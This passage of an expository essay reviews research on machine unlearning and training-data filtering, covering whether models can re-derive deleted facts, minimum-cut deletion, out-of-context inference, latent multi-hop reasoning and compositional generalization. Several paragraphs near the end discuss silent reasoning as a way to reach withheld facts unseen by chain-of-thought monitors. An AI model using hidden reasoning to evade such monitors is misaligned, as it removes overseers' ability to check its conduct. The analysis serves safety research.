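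Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a language-model judge. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about facts that might connect the target's subject to its object in up to three steps, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how firmly the target followed from these facts alone. The forgetting score is the average proportional fall in this rating.

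In most settings, the score was at least 20 percent lower than one based on the target fact alone. For example, one version of NPO on Qwen scored 0.389 when the judge was given only the target fact and 0.244 when it was given the supporting facts, while 94 percent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Some of the larger percentage drops mean little because the method had hardly deleted anything. On Llama, the score for a method that trains on random answers fell 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

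One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was uncertain about this fact, but the judge could still infer it because the model retained two others, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Most people would call that a good guess rather than a deduction, but on a sample of 50 targets the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students. When the judge rated a target as easier to infer than the students did, the target often had 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the students had probably missed a way to infer it from them.

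Because the judge is a separate and more capable model, this test measures what a user could recompose from the unlearned model's answers. It doesn't show whether the unlearned model would reach the same conclusion by itself.

### Questions that pass through the deleted fact

Multi-hop benchmarks ask the unlearned model itself questions that need several facts in a row. In *GONE* (2026), Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong train a model to unlearn a fact using only the direct question, then ask questions that take two or three steps. For example, they would ask a model that has unlearned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize which physicist who developed relativity won one. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France.

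The answers to these questions depend on the deleted fact, but the fact can't be deduced from them. If the model answers "Europe", it has probably not deduced Louis Joseph's nationality from something else. Either unlearning only suppressed the nationality, which is still stored, or the model made a reasonable guess from a French name. The same reasoning applies to the learner who fails multiplication but can find areas.

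Qian and colleagues test six unlearning methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using six forms of reasoning. They measure the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 59 percent on direct questions and by 63.5 percent on chains like the one about Louis Joseph. It fell by only 34.9 percent on questions that the model could answer by elimination, and by 27.6 percent on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. A model can deduce an answer by elimination without having it stored, if it can rule out every other candidate.

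In 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, at least one form of reasoning leaked more than the direct question, but picking the worst of six noisy scores would produce about 15 such cases by chance. Chains, the form that most benchmarks use, leaked more than direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations, or about half. The large gaps on particular forms are better evidence that a direct question can miss knowledge a model still has. Qian and colleagues also find that other recovery techniques can bring back some deleted answers.

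Dahal and colleagues report that their unlearning method scores a perfect 1.000 for forgetting on multi-hop questions with Llama 3 8B, but only 0.725 when the question asks for the fact in reverse. The model's score on unrelated facts about the same subjects falls only slightly, from 0.728 before unlearning to 0.698. Keeping these facts is easier than usual, however, because they were deliberately chosen so that nobody could reconstruct the target from them. The result shows that a model can keep facts that are useless for the deduction, which the family example gave no reason to doubt.

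### Cutting every path to a fact

If a deleted fact can be deduced from the facts that remain, a developer can delete some of those too, ideally as few as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* for facts from the Harry Potter novels. In one of their examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from both being children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

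They first search for paths of related facts that link the target's subject to its object. They ask the model for facts about the subject, follow each one to a new person or thing, and repeat until they reach the object or a length limit. They also decode names from the model's intermediate layers to find connections missing from its answers. Another language model then discards any path whose facts do not together support the target, and the researchers drop facts that the original model does not recall confidently.

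The remaining supporting facts form a network. A *cut* is a set of facts whose deletion breaks every path in the network from the target's subject to its object. Each fact has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and the *minimum cut* is the cut with the lowest total weight. The following example uses invented confidences for the Weasleys.

| Supporting fact | Cost of deleting it |
|---|---|
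| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.70 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.60 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.95 |

One path runs from Ron to Ginny through Arthur and another through Molly. Deleting the lowest-weight fact on each, that Arthur is Ron's father and that Molly is Ginny's mother, gives a total weight of 1.30. But this leaves a longer path, because Molly is Ron's mother, she is married to Arthur, and Arthur is Ginny's father. Deleting the marriage as well would raise the total to 2.25. Deleting both facts about Ginny's parents instead breaks every path with a total of 1.50. The developer then adds the target fact to the deletion list and runs an ordinary unlearning method on the whole list.

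Weighting facts by the model's confidence in them protects the high-confidence facts. These aren't necessarily the most useful, so a developer might prefer different weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using the 100 facts with the most supporting paths for each model. The table shows the results for a version of NPO that also trains on facts the model should keep. Nearby knowledge is the share of answers that did not change for facts within three links of a target, excluding the target and its supporting facts.

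| What the method deletes | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

On Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts makes forgetting almost complete but badly damages nearby knowledge. The cut keeps most of that knowledge, but forgetting is much weaker. On Qwen, the cut comes close to achieving near-complete forgetting while keeping nearby knowledge. The results may differ because the search missed more paths on Gemma. It found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 found by searching a reference map made from the novels. On Qwen, the figures were 2,618 and 3,197. The cut can only be relied on to break paths that the search found, but the score counts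 those in the reference map.

Part of the gain on Qwen also comes from training on more examples, since the cut raised their number from 100 to 236. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only list to 236 examples without any cut, forgetting rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of the improvement to 0.883 seen with the cut.

Forgetting becomes harder as the list of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score over five unlearning methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the added targets. A developer removing a whole subject would have far more than 200 targets.

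All these forgetting scores measure whether the model still knows the supporting facts. A path counts as broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise its score depends on how far confidence in its weakest fact has dropped. The score excludes the target fact, and nobody tests whether the model deduces it. A badly damaged model can therefore get a perfect forgetting score. Gradient ascent on Gemma, applied to all the supporting facts, scored 1.000 for forgetting and zero for nearby knowledge.

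### Whether the model makes the deduction itself

A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, could in principle combine the retained facts without help. Recent work on unlearning addresses this possibility. *REDaCT* (2026) defines the goal for such models as preventing both the written reasoning and the answer from revealing or indirectly reconstructing deleted information. *CiPO* (2026) uses a judge model to rate, from 0 to 1, how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the deleted fact. Using one scale for all three is sensible if the aim is to stop leaks, but the rating cannot distinguish a fact the model deduced from one it never lost.

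Evidence from models with nothing deleted suggests that recall is the more common explanation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it, without reasoning first, when given the passage leading up to it. Models failed at least some plainly worded questions about some of their stored facts, and letting them reason first recovered 40 to 65 percent of those facts. Reasoning less often produced a fact that did not seem to be stored.

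So if a reasoning model states a fact it has supposedly unlearned, we should first suspect that the fact was never removed. But Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from their context, so a model had little chance of deducing them. Wyatt's parentage would be much easier to deduce. Experiments that keep a fact out of the training data and leave only scattered hints avoid confusing recall with deduction, because the model has no stored fact to recall.

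### Does good reasoning make selective deletion impossible?

The family example illustrates a general argument against removing single pieces of knowledge. If A and B together imply C, a model that knows A and B and reasons well can derive C again. To get rid of C, a developer has to delete A or B, weaken the model's reasoning, or train the model not to infer C.

All of these options have drawbacks. A and B may be harmless facts that the developer wanted to keep. A model that cannot combine facts would be of little use for other tasks. Training the model to combine all facts except these two may also be difficult, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns more readily than patterns with exceptions. Even if it worked, it would only suppress the deduction, and a user could still ask for A and B separately and combine them without the model.

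The same argument applies if a developer leaves C out of the training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce pictures that resemble him, because models generalise beyond their training data. A developer can identify and remove particular documents or images before training, but cannot do the same with a pattern that the model learns across many of them.

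Still, the argument shows only that deleting C requires deleting other facts too, not that it is impossible. The minimum cut estimates how many. On Gemma, it added 132 supporting facts to the list of 100 targets, compared with 539 if all the supporting facts had to be deleted. That list is short relative to the reference map of 4,122 facts drawn from the novels, although the actual damage spread beyond it.

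The argument also doesn't apply to a fact outside the deductive closure of the rest, meaning one that the other facts don't imply. Even a perfect reasoner can lose such a fact and keep all the others. A phone number is usually like this. A developer can also remove a whole cluster of facts and keep everything outside it, as long as no combination of outside facts implies something inside. This holds regardless of how densely the facts inside imply one another or how much they imply about the outside. For example, a developer could remove every fact about Camila Flores's entire family, because facts about real people or other families don't imply any of them.

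This is the main reply to the argument, and it is strongest for private data and obscure facts. The experiments give it some support, since the damage from unlearning tends to stay close to the targets. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 in the two Llama models that Wu and colleagues tested, the models kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. In the Gemma test, deleting all the supporting facts with the NPO variant cut nearby knowledge to 0.196, but the score on a general knowledge test was 0.748, compared with 0.762 after deleting only the targets. The drawback is that deleting the whole cluster also removes everything harmless in it.

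Another reply is that a conclusion may follow from the remaining facts but take too many steps to reach in practice. The deductions in these tests take two or three steps. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete three steps 86 percent of the time, but 30 steps only 21 percent of the time, if errors are independent and it never checks its work. The number of steps offers less protection against better reasoners, though. At 99.5 percent per step, the model would complete all 30 steps 86 percent of the time.

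People worked out every existing technology from what was known before it, so a route must exist, but they relied on experiments as well as reasoning. For a subject such as hazardous biology, recovery depends on how much of the retained knowledge bears on the deleted facts and how many steps it takes to deduce them. Neither can be determined from the definitions.

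## Inferring a withheld fact from scattered hints

When a developer filters a fact out of the training data, the remaining documents may still contain evidence about it, even if no single one states or implies it. The deductions about the Flores and Weasley families needed only a handful of facts, but this kind of evidence can be spread across thousands of documents, each of which narrows the answer down a little.

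In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact by combining scattered hints. They worried that a developer might censor every statement of a hazardous fact but leave hints to it elsewhere in the training data. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, inductive because the model has to combine many observations, and out-of-context because the observations appear only in its training data, not in the prompt. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

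### A city known only by its distances

The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and another place, nearly always a named city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

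One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the named one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers added an error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance so that the model couldn't match memorised figures. With 500 named cities for each label, the documents together still fixed the location well.

When asked which city a label stood for, the ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. A model that had learned only which five cities were involved, and picked among them at random, would be right 20 percent of the time. When asked to choose a typical local dish from five options, four of them from nearby countries, the models gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent. No fine-tuning document mentioned food, so the models must have combined the inferred location with facts about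 the country learned before fine-tuning.

The task was easier because every document included an instruction explaining that the labels stood for real cities, and because the cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even if the documents gave distances to places within Turkey, because its prior expectations outweighed this evidence. A fact that a developer withholds may well also have a similar, better-known wrong answer that a model could give instead.

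### Coins and functions

In the coin task, each document reports a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The biased coins land on their favoured side with probability 0.7 in the data for half of the models and 0.8 for the rest. Even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to tell 0.7 from 0.8 correctly 90 percent of the time, so a model that matches that accuracy must have combined evidence from many documents.

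When asked to choose between the two figures, all the models leaned towards 0.8. Models trained on the 0.8 coin leaned further, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly by coin. The flips had clearly affected the models, but a user with only one of them would have got the answer 0.8 whichever coin it was trained on.

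In the function task, each document gives an input and output of a function with a meaningless name. For a function that divides by three and rounds down, a document might pair 19 with 6. After training on these documents, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, but its success was erratic. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often giving x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference. Models trained on another set of functions could define x + 883, so unfamiliar numbers were not the obstacle.

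When the models had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percent, even though the training data included such combinations of other functions.

Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. Results varied considerably between training runs and with the wording of the question, and they were worst for complicated structures. In one version, the model had to discover that its training data mixed two unnamed functions. It did better than the baseline but poorly overall. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that a dangerous subject would require. They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both.

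The training data were unusually favourable too. Each hidden city was the subject of a fifth of the documents, whereas hints in ordinary training data would be surrounded by irrelevant text. However, Treutlein and colleagues note that the greater variety of ordinary data could help a model.

### The same evidence in the prompt

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. It essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, and raising the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little difference. The newer GPT-4o did better on the city task, but not as well as the fine-tuned models.

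These results don't show that hints matter more in the training data than in a prompt. Training used about 5,000 documents per city, while the prompt held at most 200. More importantly, the model had to answer without writing anything down first, and a person given 200 distances would probably fail under the same restriction.

Written reasoning should help the fine-tuned models too, though Treutlein and colleagues did not test it. A model that computes x + 5 correctly but cannot define the function could write down the outputs for 0, 1 and 2, which are 5, 6 and 7, and conclude that the function adds 5. The city models predicted distances to faraway cities that were not in their training data with a typical error of 283 kilometres. A model could list several of these predictions and work out which location fits them. A user with a map could do the same after asking the model for the distances.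 The 56 percent therefore probably underestimates how often the hidden city could be identified.

### Two facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, measured how much written reasoning matters when a model has to combine just two facts. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". In this example, the model had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

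For 450 of the chains, the training data included this two-step question along with the single facts, to teach the models to answer such questions. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, in separate documents, with 30 phrasings of each fact. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and tested them on those 243 chains.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered most of the two-step questions correctly when they wrote out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could measure the probability of each answer in two of the models, and in both, the right city was no more probable than a random city from the test.

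The order in which a model looks up facts does not seem to explain the failure. A language model passes a question through layers in sequence, each working on the previous one's output. If the model identifies Russ's wife only in a late layer, it cannot look up her birthplace in an earlier one. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy would be around 50 percent rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

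The models did answer some questions silently when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other chains. The researchers also tested nine leading models of the time on real facts. Without written reasoning, those models failed completely on more than half of the question categories. The researchers concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts silently, and suggested this might be a fundamental limitation.

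Balesni and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in a 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revision adds an experiment in which only one of the two facts is invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions. It therefore joined the facts roughly a third as often as its recall would have allowed, which is far from reliable but well above chance. The food questions in the city task also combined a new fact, the location, with one the model already knew, the cuisine.

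The revision warns that tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to infer withheld facts. A model may answer a question about real facts because it has memorised the answer, and it may fail on invented facts because fine-tuning is an artificial way to learn them.

### Why the silent step fails

GPT-3.5 could combine hints from thousands of documents about a city, yet the more capable GPT-4o could not combine two facts about a married couple. This is probably because training rewards the first inference but not the second. Every document about City 50337 uses the same label, so treating that label as Paris improves the model's predictions on all of them. Connecting Russ with Showing doesn't make any document about Russ or Hay easier to predict. The model therefore infers the city's identity during training, but it has to connect Russ with Showing when it answers the question.

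Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked inside models to see what goes wrong at that point. Shi taught three models of seven or eight billion parameters facts that contradicted what they had learned, such as a new nationality for someone, and then asked questions that combined a new fact with another fact, such as who was head of state of that person's country. The models stated the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time but got about 30 percent of the combined questions right. They got just over half right on the same questions with the original facts.

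Fine-tuning had mainly changed the layers near the output, which determine the next word. The lookup of the head of state begins in the middle layers, where the representation of the person's country still resembled that of the old country. Shi recovered much of the lost accuracy by replacing it with the model's own representation of the new country. Adding a term to the training objective that produces the same representation raised accuracy on the combined questions to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than for facts the models had learned before fine-tuning.

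*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* studies the problem by looking at how much information a model can store. Its results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice, presumably once for each step, to answer two-step questions without writing out its reasoning. If it does write out its reasoning, learning each fact once is enough.

The silent failure depends at least partly on how a model learned the facts, and a change in training can remove much of it. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on it to stop a model from combining two halves of a withheld fact.

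### Where newer models stand

Later work has extended what models can infer inductively. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained always to choose the risky option could then report that they were risky. The results in *Connecting the Dots* go no further than GPT-4 and Llama 3, so they don't show how a late-2026 model would do on the city task.

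More recent work has measured silent recall, where the main difficulty is ruling out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without knowing the year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

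Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoided shortcuts by linking unrelated facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step questions. The table shows how two later models did with and without a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. The count gives a model more computation without letting it reason in words.

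| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with counting | Three steps | Three steps, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, and marked a response wrong if it returned any reasoning. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning the text, which would have inflated its scores. In another test, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed. With the question and tables repeated, it correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and over 75 percent of the four-step ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from recalling the facts silently, more than from following the chain.

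Small models do badly even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt gave three people's birth years, listed who else was born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50 percent of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

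Leading models have improved quickly since Greenblatt's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. Like recalling scattered facts, mental arithmetic requires a model to carry intermediate results forward without writing them down, though the two tasks are not the same.

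OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that silent reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some design changes also improve it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. If the report is right, the order in which facts are stored across the layers would matter less, because a lookup that came too late on one pass could be used on the next.

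### Which traces give a withheld fact away

A filter that searches for statements of a fact would find nothing to remove in the city data, because no document states which city the label stands for. A model can still infer the city because many documents concern the same label and one familiar city fits them all. Removing some of those documents may do little to prevent this, since three accurate distances are enough in principle to locate the city, though GPT-3.5 had distances to 500 named cities.

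The answer also has to be something the model can already represent. GPT-3.5 could represent Paris and subtraction before the experiment, so the documents only had to link each to a new label. A developer who filters out a whole subject withholds its concepts as well as the statements about it. The model would then have to construct the answer instead of selecting a concept it can already represent, and none of these tasks tests that.

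If what remains of a withheld fact is two separate facts that the model can recall, most of the protection disappears once the model can reason in writing. Models that did no better than chance on questions about the invented couples answered most of them correctly when they first wrote down the spouse's name. Tests that allow only immediate answers will therefore underestimate what filtered or unlearned models can recover, so developers should also test them with written reasoning and with questions that lead through the intermediate steps.

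Silent inference also matters because it might go unnoticed. If a model needs to write out the steps to a withheld fact, a monitor that reads its reasoning can stop the model before it answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

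## Whether training on separate skills gives their combination

Knowledge space theory leaves open whether a language model that has every part of a skill can combine them. Researchers test this by training a model on separate skills, excluding every problem that combines those skills from the training data, and then giving it the excluded problems. A model that solves them shows *compositional generalization*, which means succeeding at a combination of known parts without having trained on it.

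Results on this test can be misleading because a model may fail if it never properly learned the separate skills, or pass because it had already seen them combined. Large models are trained on so much text that earlier exposure is hard to rule out, so most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks.

### The view that models match familiar fragments

An influential early study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), found very little compositional generalization. It tested OpenAI's models of the time on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list under a constraint. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59 percent of the time, although someone who knows the rules of long multiplication can multiply any such pair.

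The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure. When a model solved a problem, the partial calculations it required had appeared in training more often than when the model failed. A model that had learned the procedure but was more reliable with familiar numbers would show the same pattern. But that doesn't explain as easily why, for one size of multiplication missing from the training data, 82.3 percent of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

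Results from later models weakened this view without refuting it. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of responses that earn a reward more likely. The model initially solved about 30 percent of logic puzzles like those in *Faith and Fate*. After training on easy puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on easy ones and 53 on harder ones. The failures of 2023 were therefore not inherent to this kind of model, at least on this task.

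However, Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-zero as problems became more complex. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) still describes models as unreliable at combining familiar skills, though the same models can solve superhuman tasks.

### Composing invented functions

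Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wanted to be sure that a model had learned the separate skills and had never seen them combined. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "balloon" into "balon". Another reverses the string. Nesting the two turns "balloon" into "nolab".

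In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems that each used a single function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways, always with the definitions hidden. They trained on only some of the functions and tested on the rest, so a model trained on nested functions had not been trained on nestings of the test functions.

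The researchers trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning on single functions and another on pairs, rewarding only the correct final string. They trained a third copy on pairs with *rejection fine-tuning*, a supervised method in which the model generates solutions, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model trains to imitate the rest.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
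|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90 percent of single-function problems right. If it had applied both functions in a pair that reliably, it would have solved about 81 percent of pairs. On problems with three functions, more than half of its responses ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function, and most of the others misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake in applying one of the functions. It also improved on problems more deeply nested than any it had practised, solving about 15 percent of those with four functions, up from 1 percent.

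Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill. On problems with five functions, its lead over the model from the first stage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. If reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, as other researchers have argued, the first-stage model should have caught up when given many attempts.

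The first stage may have caused part of the failure, though. It used about 116,000 single-function solutions, which could have trained the model to apply only one function. Nested functions are common in computer code, so Llama had almost certainly been trained on them before. Reinforcement learning may then have restored an ability that the first stage had damaged. Either way, practice in combining some functions helped the model combine others.

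The practice also helped on a different task, Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target using each given number at most once. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 − 14 + 18. A model with basic Countdown training solved about 17 percent of the three-number problems. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, or to 35 percent if the training included pairs of functions. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely.

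This is a problem for a developer who withholds only examples of a dangerous combination. A model can learn to combine skills on harmless tasks, as any useful model must, and then apply that ability to the component skills it has kept. But the complete failure without Countdown training supports removing the component skills themselves.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning was essential, because rejection fine-tuning on pairs did so badly. The choice of functions may have contributed to that poor result. Some of the 25 functions often leave a string unchanged. For example, reversing the order of words does nothing to a single word. A model that skips such a function still gets the right answer, and rejection fine-tuning then trains it to keep skipping functions. Reinforcement learning also rewards answers that are correct by chance, but it discourages skipping whenever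 that produces a wrong answer.

### Learning to combine language skills from examples

Supervised training can teach a model to combine skills when a more capable model writes the examples. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Skill-Mix, an existing test in which a model must display several named language skills in a short text on a given topic. A text with three skills can have at most two sentences, so the model cannot give each skill its own sentence.

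Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on 13,957 texts, written by GPT-4, that each displayed one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. Another 48 skills, from areas such as logic and common sense, appeared only one at a time. The researchers then asked the models to combine skills from this group of 48. GPT-4 graded the results, and a model succeeded if any of its three attempts displayed every requested skill, kept to the topic and the length limit, and made sense.

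| Skills per training text | Llama: one skill | Llama: three | Llama: four | Mistral: one skill | Mistral: three | Mistral: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46% | 4% | 1% | 85% | 8% | 1% |
| One | 87% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 20% | 5% |
| One or two | 95% | 25% | 5% | 97% | 37% | 17% |
| One to three | 96% | 37% | 9% | 97% | 49% | 26% |

Training on single skills made Llama much better at single skills but hardly better at combining three. Mistral gained more from this training, perhaps because it was already better at combining skills. Training on texts that combined literary skills made both models better at combining other, quite different skills, and at combining more skills than any training text contained. The trend was similar when Claude 3 Opus graded the models' outputs instead of GPT-4, so the gains were not simply due to GPT-4 favouring its own style.

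Skill-Mix is easier than recomposing a removed skill in one respect, because the prompt names the skills to combine. A model recomposing a removed skill must work out which parts it needs and in what order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that recognising the composition and matching skills to its steps are crucial for success. The skills in Skill-Mix also do not form a chain in which each step needs the result of the last.

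### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun and colleagues designed their mathematics benchmark, OMEGA, to distinguish three ways a model might use what it has learned: solving harder problems of the same kind, combining skills it learned separately, and finding a new strategy. The table gives an example of each.

| Ability | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a dodecagon |
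| Combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the real roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| New strategy | Solve a cubic equation by testing candidate fractions | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, where that method fails |

In each setting, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems. It improved on problems harder than those it trained on, though unevenly. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty but only 8 points above it. On problems that combined two skills, accuracy typically rose by only about 6 points, even when the model had learned both skills well. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

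Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results on combined skills to the absence of combined problems in the training data. Their own model failed in the same way when it was trained only on single functions. This probably explains most of the failures, but some may also occur because the model had not learned the separate skills well enough. Training raised the success rate on one skill, a kind of pattern matching, only from 6 to 22 percent, and a model that usually fails a step cannot be expected to solve a problem that requires it.

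The polynomial example has a different problem. Its two polynomials are

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

Their greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common and might conclude that they share no factor. To succeed, it would need to factor the polynomials or adapt the integer method to them, and training had taught it neither. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this combination.

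Problems that need a new strategy are harder still, because the idea that solves them is not among the trained skills. In the last example in the table, substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into a quadratic in t⁵, but testing candidate fractions does not suggest this substitution. Training can also make a model less flexible. On one type of matrix problem, the model solved 70 percent of the test problems before reinforcement learning on the familiar method, which lowered this by 30 points.

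### How errors add up over a chain

A model that combines skills properly can still make a mistake at any step of a long deduction or similar task. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is about 60 percent for ten steps at 95 percent each.

Dziri and colleagues used a similar calculation to argue that models must fail on long problems. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step, c the probability that a chain which has gone wrong comes right again at the next step, and sₙ the probability that it is right after n steps. Then

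$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}).$$

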